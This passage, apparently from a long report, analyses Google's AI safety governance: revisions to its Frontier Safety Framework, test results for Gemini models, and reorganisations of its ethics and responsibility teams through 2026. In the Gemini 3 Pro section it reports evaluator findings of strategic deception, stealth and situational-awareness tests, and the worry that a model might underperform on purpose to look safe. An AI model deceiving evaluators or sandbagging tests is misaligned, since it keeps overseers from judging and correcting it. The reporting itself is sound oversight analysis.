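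Seven months later, Google dropped both the clause and the sentence about putting a model on hold in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), but it extended the approval rule to more releases. Version 2.0 had required an approved safety case only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. A company could have avoided the rule for months by calling a model experimental. Version 3.0 required approval before any external deployment. For models that could speed up AI research, it also required approval before large-scale use inside Google, where such a model might do harm without reaching the public.

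Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. The tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also covers models so good at avoiding oversight that Google could not rule out that they would undermine human control. A model at this tier needs no safety case, but the governance function must still accept the risk that remains after safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes the new tier as a way to track some risks earlier.

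The new lower tier partly offsets an earlier change. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its CCLs to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous governance. Narrower definitions would let more models pass without a safety case, and the new tier brings some of those back under review.

Version 3.1 also lets Google skip the full capability assessment before giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. A new section on governance describes "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" and clearly defined responsibilities, but does not identify the governance function or who holds those responsibilities.

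Since 2024, Google has made the requirement to get approval firmer but has again become vaguer about who gives it. The loss of the councils' names may matter less than it seems, because Google worded the clause loosely, and a company that reorganises so often has a practical reason to leave names out. Still, in March 2025 a reader could at least find the names of three councils that might have approved a response plan.

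The later versions also give Google more freedom to continue developing a model. Google still needs adequate security against theft to do so, but it needs safeguards that protect the public from misuse only if it releases the model outside Google.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling that first version experimental, and published the model card weeks later. An AI governance expert described the card as "meager" and "worrisome", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

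Campaigners thought the delay broke a promise Google had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies to governments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release had violated these pledges. It prepared the document as background to an open letter, which about 60 UK MPs and peers signed and which was published in August 2025. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by outside organisations.

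Google's reply addressed whether it had tested the model, and a missing model card does not show that it hadn't. But the critics were also asking whether outsiders could check. On the day of the release they could not, and they had no model card showing how the model had done on dangerous capabilities. Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

The label "experimental" mattered here, as it had with Bard two years earlier. Under version 2.0 of the FSF, an experimental release probably did not count as general availability, so Google would not have needed an approved safety case even for a model at a CCL. Google did not have to rely on this gap because it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCLs. Version 3.0 closed the gap with a wider rule.

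### Why Google released Gemini 3 Pro

Google published its safety results for Gemini 3 Pro alongside the model's launch in November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) illustrates how the company turns test results into a decision.

| Danger | Main tests | Result | Alert threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Knowledge questions, and experts trying to extract useful help | Generally accurate, but without enough new or detailed information | No |
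| Cyberattacks | 12 hard tasks and 13 simulated attacks from start to finish | Solved 11 of the 12 tasks and none of the 13 attacks | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | A study of 610 people's opinions and behaviour | No significant increase over Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| Automated AI research | Five research engineering tasks | About double Gemini 2.5's score on two tasks, similar on the others | No |
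| Undermining human control | 4 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness | Passed 1 and 3 | None reported |

Google concluded that the model had reached none of the CCLs. Under version 3.0, that was enough to make the severe risks acceptable. Google still launched the model with safeguards against cyberattacks and CBRN misuse, as a precaution.

The cyberattack result was the closest. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard tasks, each of which tested a single step, such as exploiting a known weakness in a program. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut in two of those, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved both properly. The model also had 75 attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once, which is appropriate for a test meant to detect danger because an attacker can also keep trying.

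With few of the old tasks left unsolved, Google relied on the new simulated attacks to show that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the CCL. Each required several steps in a row, such as finding a weak point, breaking in, mapping the network and breaking in again. The model completed none of the attacks. This is reassuring, but Google called the results preliminary and did not report how far the model got, which the score of zero doesn't show because it gives no credit for partial progress.

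The CBRN result is harder to interpret because Google changed the standard. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the CBRN alert threshold under version 2.0, and for a time Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology laboratory problems, but it did not reach the alert threshold, because Google measured it against version 3.0.

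Google's reason for the change is fair. The test in Version 2.0 was whether a model could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. The test in Version 3.0 is whether the help would lead to additional expected harm in particular scenarios. A model can know a lot of biology without giving a would-be attacker the practical instructions they lack, and Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time in finding public information. Outside testers came to similar conclusions. But Google itself changed the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether the model had reached it, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

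Outside evaluators also found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but thought it was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't good enough at hiding what it did or at understanding its own situation. Because this argument for release depended more on the model's limits than on its good behaviour, it would not work for a later model that had the same tendency and passed most of the stealth tests.

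In some transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified its environment as artificial. This also complicates these tests, because a model that can do so might deliberately underperform to avoid looking dangerous. Google checked for this and found no examples.

Google wrote only that the release was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes", without saying who made the decision. The Launch Review forum may have been part of those processes, since Google described it three months later as the body that approves models. Google did name the committee that approved the manipulation study of 610 volunteers, its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, whose members and chair are academics from outside the company.

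Google published less about the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ran the framework's tests but gave only a quick summary of the results, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a critical review. Google reported that the model had improved at AI research and in the abilities relevant to misalignment, but concluded that it was too inconsistent to reach a CCL. The summary did not include detailed scores that readers could use to judge how inconsistent the model was.

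### Gemini 4 Argon

The most recent major release came with much fuller documentation. On 30 September 2026, Google announced the model as "rolling out soon" in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, which described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and the general public on 13 October, in a second post by Kavukcuoglu, also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

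*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, sets out Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Anca Dragan also helped lead the work on the first version of the FSF.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applied the lower tier introduced in version 3.1 and separately assessed whether the model had reached the tracked level for CBRN risks. The report also covers independent testing, monitoring of the model's actions, and a "trusted access" scheme called the Fairwind Program.

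All this gives outsiders much more to examine than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card did, but it is mostly evidence about the model. A laboratory could publish thorough test results whether or not its reviewers had a veto. Kavukcuoglu's name on the two announcements shows that he presented Argon to the public, but not whether he had to persuade anyone first.

### Has Google delayed a Gemini model because of safety?

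There is no clearly documented case of the Launch Review forum refusing or postponing a Gemini release for safety reasons. Google's description of the forum mentions approvals but gives no example of a refusal.

The closest thing to a delay that Google has described is the staged release of Gemini 2.0. Google released the model first to trusted testers and in a limited number of countries because its ability to work with several kinds of media made its possible outputs more complex. This presumably delayed access for some people, but it is weaker evidence of a veto than a refusal to release the model would be, because the developers may have planned the schedule themselves.

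Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could have been a test of the FSF, since Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL. In such cases, Google's policy is to label the model as possibly being at the CCL and add safeguards. Its later analysis found that the model was below the CCL. Google released Deep Think, but the Gemini 3 Pro report does not give the date of that analysis or identify who approved the release. If Google had not yet resolved the doubt at the time, the approval would be the most interesting decision made under the framework.

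In 2026 there were also reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. They are not evidence of a safety veto, because a model can be late for many other reasons, including disappointing performance and a shortage of computing power. But if reviewers did send a model back for another month of safety training, the public would see only that it came out a month later, and Google would have little reason to explain why.

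## What did the 2024 reorganisation change?

Google now reviews its models at Google DeepMind and its applications elsewhere in the company. This division became clearer in early 2024, when Google moved two groups of staff. Researchers who studied the harms of AI went from Google Research to Google DeepMind, and most members of RESIN, the team that ran AI Principles reviews, went to Trust and Safety. The researchers had never had a formal say over launches, so their move changed only who could advise the developers. RESIN did have a formal say, and Google has not fully explained who took it over.

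### The Ethical AI group

Margaret Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016 to work on making its products fairer. In 2017 two colleagues asked her to become their manager, and the three formed the Ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru, known for showing that some facial recognition products worked poorly on darker skin, joined as co-lead in September 2018.

The team published research and advised other parts of Google. Team members quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* said the company followed some of this advice and resisted the rest. In spring 2020, for example, Gebru wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to study whether skin tone affected how well software detected pedestrians. Google's lawyers asked the team to speak to Waymo first, and the work could start only after months of meetings. Waymo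 said it wanted any conclusions to be reliable, and it kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish them.

Publishing was very important to the team. Gebru told Bloomberg that when members could not change something from inside Google, they sometimes published a paper because outside attention could change minds at the company.

### The dispute over a paper

In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw a paper she had already submitted to a conference, or to remove the names of its five Google co-authors. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", surveyed the risks of large language models, including that they pick up prejudice from text on sites such as Reddit. It repeatedly mentioned BERT, a Google model that helped produce many US search results.

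Gebru refused to withdraw the paper. She listed conditions and wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would find a suitable date to leave. On 2 December she learned that Google had accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Google says she resigned after a disagreement about the paper. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including efforts to reduce bias in language models, and that its authors had not allowed the usual time for internal approval. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google enforced this deadline unevenly, and the co-authors said they had shown the paper to others at the company.

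The two accounts of Gebru's exit mostly differ in what they call the same exchange of emails, in which she raised the possibility of leaving and Google chose the date. Dean's criticism of the paper may have been fair, but missing references seem a weak reason to demand a withdrawal, since a conference's own reviewers can ask for them. The episode also shows that the Ethical AI team had no power to stop a language model, even though Google's managers could try to stop a paper about such models.

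Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had "exfiltrated" business-sensitive documents and other employees' private data. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that she had been sending herself emails she and Gebru had exchanged about their experiences of discrimination. These accounts may overlap, since such emails could contain information about colleagues.

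### Marian Croak's centre

The day before Google fired Mitchell, it put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new Responsible AI centre. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported that Croak would oversee the Ethical AI team and other groups working on fairness, including some that studied computer vision and language. Kacholia would no longer manage these researchers. Croak would report to Dean, who had defended Gebru's removal, so he remained in charge of the work.

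Google also changed how it reviewed research. In its 2021 update, Google wrote that it had made the process more consistent and transparent after "a prominent researcher" left. According to Bloomberg, Dean also gave the company's lawyers a permanent role in decisions about sensitive research. Some researchers thought the lawyers now had too much influence.

Croak's group grew quickly. In May 2021, according to Tech Brew, she announced a plan to double the AI ethics research staff, and by the end of the year Google expected the group to reach 200 people. It became known as Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Its projects in 2022 included a questionnaire that helped product teams judge how well they followed good practice and what to improve, but a poor result does not seem to have blocked a launch.

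The group remained separate from RESIN. Croak and Gennai (2023) presented Google's yearly progress together in *Responsible AI*, each as the head of her own team. Croak (2023) wrote in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* as a vice president of Google Research, the division that kept her researchers when Google merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023.

### Why Pichai moved the researchers

The merger left Croak's former Ethical AI team and its sister groups in a different division from the one building Gemini. In April 2024 Sundar Pichai moved these groups to Google DeepMind. In a staff memo that Google published, he said he wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He argued that this move and the transfer of other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety would clarify who was accountable at each stage of development.

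Safety was only one part of the memo. Pichai presented the changes as a way to simplify decisions and work faster, and he also moved the remaining Google Research teams that focused on building models to Google DeepMind. Moving the responsible AI researchers there too put them in the same division as the teams whose work they most needed to influence.

Pichai did not say how many researchers moved or whether they would have any say over releases.

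### How RESIN ended up in Trust and Safety

RESIN had already moved once, in 2022, when Google placed it in the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of global affairs. Google said the reason was "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called the move a sign of maturity. Some team members feared it would lead them to protect Google more than consumers, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

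The fear was reasonable, because compliance staff mainly ask whether a company might break a rule, while an ethics reviewer also has to consider harm that is legal. RESIN's new risk assessment method that year drew on the compliance office's practices and on upcoming American and European regulation. The closer link to the law may also have helped the reviewers, though, since Google required privacy reviews for every project but made AI Principles reviews optional for most teams.

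In January 2024 Jen Gennai, RESIN's founder, left her post. Her LinkedIn profile then listed her as an adviser on AI ethics and compliance at Google. Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, left for Salesforce the same month. Google split the remaining team of about 30. A spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, told Wired that 90% of the staff had moved to Trust and Safety and 10% would stay where they were. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the split.

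Four people familiar with the changes spoke to Wired anonymously. Some said Google had not told them how AI Principles reviews would work from then on. They also said the restructuring had worsened employees' worries that Google would develop products too hastily as it competed with ChatGPT.

Gabriel replied that the move to Trust and Safety put the team at "the center of our well-established trust and safety efforts", which were already part of Google's product reviews, and would strengthen its work. He declined to say how the reviews would be handled, which left open whether the team could still refuse a project.

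Trust and Safety seems to have been a sensible place to move RESIN staff. By December 2023, RESIN, Trust and Safety and the Responsible AI researchers were all testing Bard before launches, and Trust and Safety checked whether its safety results met the launch goals. In its update for that year, Google wrote that it was spreading much of its AI Principles work across different functions and building AI reviews into the systems it used to manage other business risks. So the split was probably part of a longer plan, not just a response to Gennai's departure.

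### Job cuts and weekend shifts

The former RESIN staff had just joined Trust and Safety when, in February 2024, Gemini's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Google asked Trust and Safety staff to help fix the problems while it cut jobs in one of the department's groups. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported, citing people with knowledge of the decision, that fewer than 10 of the group's roughly 250 members would lose their jobs. None of them worked directly on Gemini.

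Google described the cuts as long planned and said the reorganisation would help the team support AI products and eventually add more staff. Losing less than 4% of one group would not by itself have made much difference to safety. The workload was probably the bigger problem. A manager asked for volunteers to be on standby over the weekend to test Gemini's answers on urgent topics, and one person told Bloomberg that the wider team was overwhelmed. Some AI safety employees had also felt demoralised and powerless over the previous year, as Google launched products more quickly.

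Managers tend to put this sort of emergency ahead of an ethics review. If a chatbot is giving offensive answers today, a manager will naturally assign people to fix that first, and may leave the question of whether Google should build a new product at all until the product is nearly finished.

### Who does what now

The table compares the arrangements in 2022, before the laboratories merged, with those that Google described in 2025 and 2026.

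| Task | 2022 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of new models | RESIN at Google; a separate committee at DeepMind | The RSC advises; the Launch Review forum approves releases |
| Review of applications | RESIN, mostly on request; separate reviews in Cloud, Health and hardware | Central risk experts and forums for particular kinds of application |
| Record of past cases | RESIN's library | Undisclosed |
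| Hardest cases and company-wide policy | ATRC | Executive reviewers, names undisclosed |
| Research on the harms of AI | Mainly Croak's group in Google Research, and DeepMind | Mainly Google DeepMind |

The 2024 reorganisation brought more researchers into the same laboratory, but the most important change to model reviews came earlier. RESIN had reviewed Google's earlier language models, such as LaMDA. After the 2023 merger, the job of reviewing Gemini went to DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council instead.

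Oversight of applications changed more. In May 2024, Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), introduced by the head of Trust and Safety, Laurie Richardson, described separate risk assessments for a model and for each product that uses it. Some parts of the company, including Google Cloud, kept their own launch reviews. Google was also standardising the requirements AI features had to meet before launch. For example, by February 2025 an application that generated audio or video had to include a reliable way to mark its output as artificial, and one for children might need parental controls.

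Teams that would never have asked for a review still have to meet standard requirements, which is a big advantage over RESIN's mostly optional reviews. But requirements work best for problems that somebody has already thought of. A rule that generated video must carry a watermark, for example, doesn't settle whether Google should offer software that imitates a particular person.

### What happened to the past cases?

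RESIN's library was meant to help with this kind of question. In a 2023 case, reviewers considered Google's Universal Dubbing, which translates a video and changes the speaker's lip movements to match the new words. The same technology could make convincing deepfakes, but research with the University of Arizona found that it helped people learn a language faster. The reviewers approved it for research and education, with strict controls on access. Anyone reviewing a similar product later would want to know why they had made that exception and what conditions they had set.

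Google has not said who keeps the library now. Trust and Safety probably does, since most of RESIN's staff went there, although two of the people likely to know the cases best, Gennai and Tangdall, had left the team. Newer cases may be in the company's general risk management systems. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes a taxonomy of AI risks that helps teams identify which matter for a launch. The taxonomy is useful for spotting a danger, but it does not record how earlier reviewers weighed a danger against a benefit.

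### What became of the ATRC?

Google stopped mentioning the Advanced Technology Review Council, the group of executives who decided the hardest cases, without announcing a change. The last decisions Google attributed to it by name were made in 2022, when it reviewed LaMDA twice and put careful testing ahead of a quick launch. The executives who allowed Bard's release in March 2023 may have been the same council.

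The ATRC was already missing from Google's update for 2023, which mentioned only "senior-management oversight", so the 2024 reorganisation may not have been what ended it. It is also missing from the May 2024 report and from the descriptions of AI governance that Google published in February 2025 and February 2026.

The ATRC may have continued under another name. The Responsible AI Council that Google DeepMind described to the UK government in October 2023 had a similar job. In 2025, Google described executive reviewers "with expertise in responsible AI" who examined test results before making a launch decision and also oversaw the company's policies. Deciding cases and setting policy were the ATRC's two main powers, but Google did not say whether the reviewers formed a single council.

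In February 2026, the only senior council Google described was the AGI Futures Council, which advises but does not decide on launches. If the ATRC no longer exists, Google may have lost the one body that could review a technology such as synthetic speech and set a single rule for every product. If it still exists, outsiders know even less about it than they did in 2022.

### Should reviewers work beside developers?

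Pichai's practical case for moving the researchers is strong. Researchers who work beside the developers can ask for changes while a model is still in training, as the laboratory's internal councils can. The Ethical AI team spent months negotiating with Waymo, which shows how much time researchers can lose when another part of the company controls what they want to study.

He also argued that the moves would make accountability clearer. This makes sense up to a point, because a laboratory that employs both the developers and the safety researchers cannot easily blame another division for a problem they missed. But Google has not named the people who approve its models, so accountability is clear only inside the company, if at all.

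The reorganisation made researchers at Google DeepMind less independent, because their pay, promotion and computing power depend on leaders who also want to release Gemini on time.

However, the researchers didn't have much independence to lose. Gebru and Mitchell worked for Dean, who also led the company's wider AI research, and being outside the product divisions did not protect them. The merger put the researchers in a separate division from Gemini's developers for only about a year, and nobody seems to have designed it to protect them. For this group, the practical benefits of the 2024 move probably outweighed the loss of independence.

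RESIN's case is different. Google did not move it closer to the developers in the organisation, since its old office and Trust and Safety were both in global affairs. But RESIN lost a director and staff whose main job was to apply the AI Principles. A separate director may not have a veto, as the launch of Bard had shown, but she can take an objection to senior executives, and employees and journalists know whom to ask about it. An ethics specialist in a much larger department has to persuade that department's managers first.

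A company could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by placing researchers beside the developers and giving the final decision to people outside the laboratory. After 2024, Google DeepMind had both the advisers and the final decision, because the forum that approves models belonged to it. Google's structure still looked a little like the mixed arrangement, since Richardson led Trust and Safety at Google while King led responsibility at Google DeepMind, and the two presented the 2026 progress report together.

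## Why did the AI responsibility team leave DeepMind in 2026?

Google says it moved the AI responsibility team to bring its responsibility staff closer together. The team's roughly 90 members moved from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division in early September 2026, a month after the laboratory got a new head. Some of them objected, and Google has not explained why they could not do the same work inside the laboratory. Most of what is publicly known about the move comes from a single news report.

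### A new boss for reviewers and developers

Until 5 August, Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, and a safety reviewer who lost an argument with the Gemini developers could in principle appeal to him. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is more closely tied to the developers. In a message to staff published with Hassabis, Sundar Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Kavukcuoglu said his main concern was "the clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios.

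An appeal against Kavukcuoglu's decision would presumably go to Pichai, who has all of Google to run and who told staff in the same message that "we have to accelerate all this work". Hassabis, now the laboratory's chair, advises Kavukcuoglu and works with Pichai on long-term questions about AGI. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Neither man's message gave the chair a say over releases or mentioned the safety councils or the Launch Review forum.

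The reviewers may have lost less than this suggests. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while", so he had probably already left many decisions about Gemini to them. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an unnamed engineer similarly claimed never to have seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini part of the office. Google replied that he was present and covered both London and California hours. He is not known to have stopped a Gemini release while he had the authority to do so.

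Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive for the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president of Google and works at its California headquarters. Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California and said that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. About three weeks later, the public learned that the responsibility team, whose work included research, would leave the laboratory.

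### The race to catch up

By then, the laboratory was under heavy pressure to release better models. At a town hall in April, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but missed that date and a second one in mid-July, and it still had not released the model in early August.

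Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding abilities. This makes it less likely that safety reviewers were secretly holding the model back, although an engineer on one team might not know what the reviewers had decided. One engineer also told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time. Under these conditions, a reviewer who wants another month of tests has to ask exhausted colleagues to miss another deadline, which is a fair reason to want reviewers who work elsewhere.

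### The transfer and the objections

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the transfer after seeing the internal email that announced it, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). According to the Journal, the team mainly tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

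Staff told their managers that the move would make their research less independent and let them see less of the Gemini developers' work. Blueprint for Free Speech explains that with less access to that work, the team might not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES adds that staff feared becoming worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

Some team members asked to transfer to research groups that would stay at Google DeepMind, and Google refused. The requests show that these people took the problem seriously enough to try to leave their team. They are weaker evidence that the move would harm safety, because a researcher might also prefer a famous laboratory to a policy division for career reasons. The refusals are also ambiguous, because Google may have wanted to keep the team's expertise together, and the transferred team might have been too small to do its job if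 everyone with doubts had stayed behind. None of the accounts includes the number of people who asked.

Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Google had also used the word "inform" to describe the Responsibility and Safety Council's (RSC's) part in release decisions. Under that wording, someone will hear the team's findings, but no one has to act on them.

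All of these accounts date from the last days of August, just before the move, and describe what staff expected. No later report has shown whether those expectations were right.

### Google's likely reasons

Google's explanation is plausible, if incomplete. Trust and Safety, the central team that tests Google's products, was already part of global affairs in January 2024, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. If it is still there, the transfer put many of the people who test models in the same division as those who test the products built on them. The two groups could share tools and findings more easily, and one might warn the other about a problem in a model before it appeared in a product.

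But Pichai made nearly the opposite argument in the April 2024 memo that Google published, when he moved responsible AI researchers into the laboratory to bring them closer to the developers. Google has not said what changed in the next two years. It is also unclear how many of the 90 people had arrived in that earlier move, so some of them may have changed divisions twice.

The transfer may have had little to do with safety. Blueprint for Free Speech describes it as part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google, and one engineer told Nolan that Google's usual response to something underperforming is "a huge reorg". Staff complained about the effects of the move but, as reported, did not accuse Google of punishing the team for blocking a model. Most likely, Google was merging parts of the laboratory into the company anyway and saw the responsibility team as a central function,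 like legal or policy staff, that did not need to sit with researchers.

Google DeepMind had already combined some of these functions. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a profile online in May 2026, describes Lue as the laboratory's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. So at least some safety staff already answered to an executive who was also responsible for policy. It is unclear whether the AI responsibility team was among them, or whether Lue's teams moved in September. If the team did report to him, the transfer changed its access to developers more than its exposure to policy interests.

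### Where each safety function is now

The research groups that staff asked to join were staying at Google DeepMind, so the laboratory kept at least some of the related research. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* is the only account that names the remaining teams, but it is an unsigned summary and deserves less trust than the press reports. It lists teams for model behaviour, privacy and security, and says the departing team would keep access to the laboratory's computing resources.

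Technical safety and alignment research probably stayed as well, since it fits the description of work on model behaviour. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its AGI safety research, also wrote the October post on Gemini 4 Argon with Popa. This suggests that technical safety researchers still work closely with the Gemini developers, though it does not prove which division employs those researchers.

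The tests under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) seem to have been divided. CBRN weapons are one of the main dangers the framework covers, so a team that tests for them was doing at least part of the FSF testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still has a long section on CBRN risks, so the transfer did not end CBRN assessments. But Google published the report in October, only weeks after the move, and the team may have done much of the testing while still at Google DeepMind. Google's next major model will provide better evidence of how the transfer affected this work.

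The RSC's position is the hardest to establish. The council was still reviewing ethics and safety assessments in December 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), and it depends on staff to write them. A Google DeepMind job advertisement, still online in June 2026, was for someone to do this work and advise the council, among others. If these staff belonged to the AI responsibility team, the council now gets its main briefing papers from another division. If they did not, it may work much as before.

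It is just as unclear who leads the council now. Google DeepMind listed two co-chairs in March, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King. Ibrahim has since changed jobs, and King, as vice president for responsibility, may well have moved with the team. Google has not confirmed this or named new chairs. The council still existed in late August, shortly before the transfer, when Google named it on its public policy site as a contributor to the safety of its robotics work.

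| Function | Probable location since September 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN tests by the AI responsibility team | Global affairs | Press reports of an internal email |
| Studies of chatbots' psychological effects | Global affairs | Press reports of an internal email |
| Teams for model behaviour, privacy and security | Google DeepMind | One unsigned summary |
| Technical safety and alignment research | Google DeepMind | Inference from the same summary and from staff who publish on Gemini |
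| Other FSF tests, such as cyberattacks and automated AI research | Unknown | Google has not said who runs them |
| Staff who prepare the RSC's assessments | Unknown | At Google DeepMind in a job advertisement online in June 2026 |
| RSC co-chairs | Unknown | Ibrahim and King in March 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Led by Shane Legg in March 2026; no reported change |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Google's February 2026 report; no reported change |
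| Trust and Safety | Global affairs | A press report from January 2024 |

### Can distance protect reviewers?

The case for the transfer is stronger than it seems from the staff's objections. If the team had stayed in the laboratory, its most senior boss would have been Kavukcuoglu, whose success depends on Gemini. A manager in global affairs has less to lose if a model is late, and can take a dispute to Pichai without first going through the person responsible for the launch.

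Google DeepMind had already accepted part of this argument by having people other than the developers run its assurance evaluations. Moving the testers to another division separates them further from the developers.

But RESIN's history is discouraging. The team was already in global affairs when its members judged Bard unready in March 2023. They could still object from there but had no veto, and Google launched the chatbot anyway.

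The same problem remains in 2026, since Google has not announced any move of the Launch Review forum. The transfer therefore took many of the people who look for risks out of the laboratory and left the launch decision there, the reverse of what would seem to be the safest arrangement. Distance helps a reviewer who can refuse a launch, because it makes the refusal easier to stick to. For an adviser, distance also has a drawback, because a development team can more easily ignore someone it rarely meets.

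### What a policy division wants

Global affairs also has its own interests. It represents Google to governments, and it can argue against a new law more easily if the company's research has not found the harm the law is meant to prevent. Suppose, hypothetically, that Google was lobbying against limits on chatbots for teenagers when the team found that long conversations with a chatbot made some lonely users more isolated. A manager could delay publication without falsifying anything, by asking for a larger sample or asking the team to wait until after the vote, and both requests might sound reasonable.

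CBRN testing is probably less exposed to this pressure. Policy staff have no obvious reason to want a model that helps people make weapons, and a scandal over one would hurt their work with governments as much as it hurt the developers. They may even be more cautious than a product manager, because they would have to explain the failure to ministers and regulators. The studies of psychological effects are more vulnerable, because their results are harder to reduce to a pass or a fail and the remedy could be to make a popular product less engaging.

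Google DeepMind has a conflict of interest over the same studies, since Kavukcuoglu also runs the Gemini app. The team moved from a boss who wants people to use the app to a division that wants governments not to regulate it. It is hard to say in general which is worse for an honest study, but only the division has a professional interest in how the findings look in public.

Access to models during development is a more serious problem for both kinds of work. If the team kept its computing resources, it can still run large tests, but testers also need to know what to look for. A tester who hears at lunch that developers are giving a model a longer memory can start planning a study of how it affects people who confide in the model every day, while a tester in another division may not learn about the memory until the finished model arrives two weeks before launch. Google could largely solve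 this with formal rules, such as a right to read development plans and test unfinished versions of a model. It has not said whether the team has such rights.

The staff's worry about access seems better founded than Google's assurance. Almost any team that moves out of the laboratory is likely to lose everyday contact with developers, while any gain in independence depends on powers that Google has not announced. This is a judgement about incentives, and a few facts could change the conclusion.

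### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from comparing models released before and after September 2026. Google could count the serious problems eventually found in each model and calculate what share the team had caught before launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team caught 16 of 20 such problems in the year before the move but only 10 of 20 in the year after. That would suggest it had lost access, especially if the missed problems involved features it had learned about late. If it still caught 16 of 20, the staff's fears about spotting risks would look exaggerated.

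Google's response to the team's objections would indicate how independent the team was. If the team advised against more launches after the move, and Google delayed some of them, distance from the developers would seem to be helping. The number of objections alone would be a poor guide, because a fall could mean that models had become safer, that testers knew less, or that testers had stopped bothering to object.

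Google has published none of these figures. Outsiders can watch for weaker signs, such as whether the model reports keep describing CBRN tests in the same detail and whether outside testers start finding dangers that Google missed. They can also count the studies of chatbots' psychological effects. If the team keeps publishing findings that embarrass Google, particularly while governments are debating rules for chatbots, the worry about a lobbying division will have been largely mistaken. A long silence would be harder to interpret, because such studies can take years and some of the people who would have written them may have left.

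## Do these bodies control who may use Google's AI?

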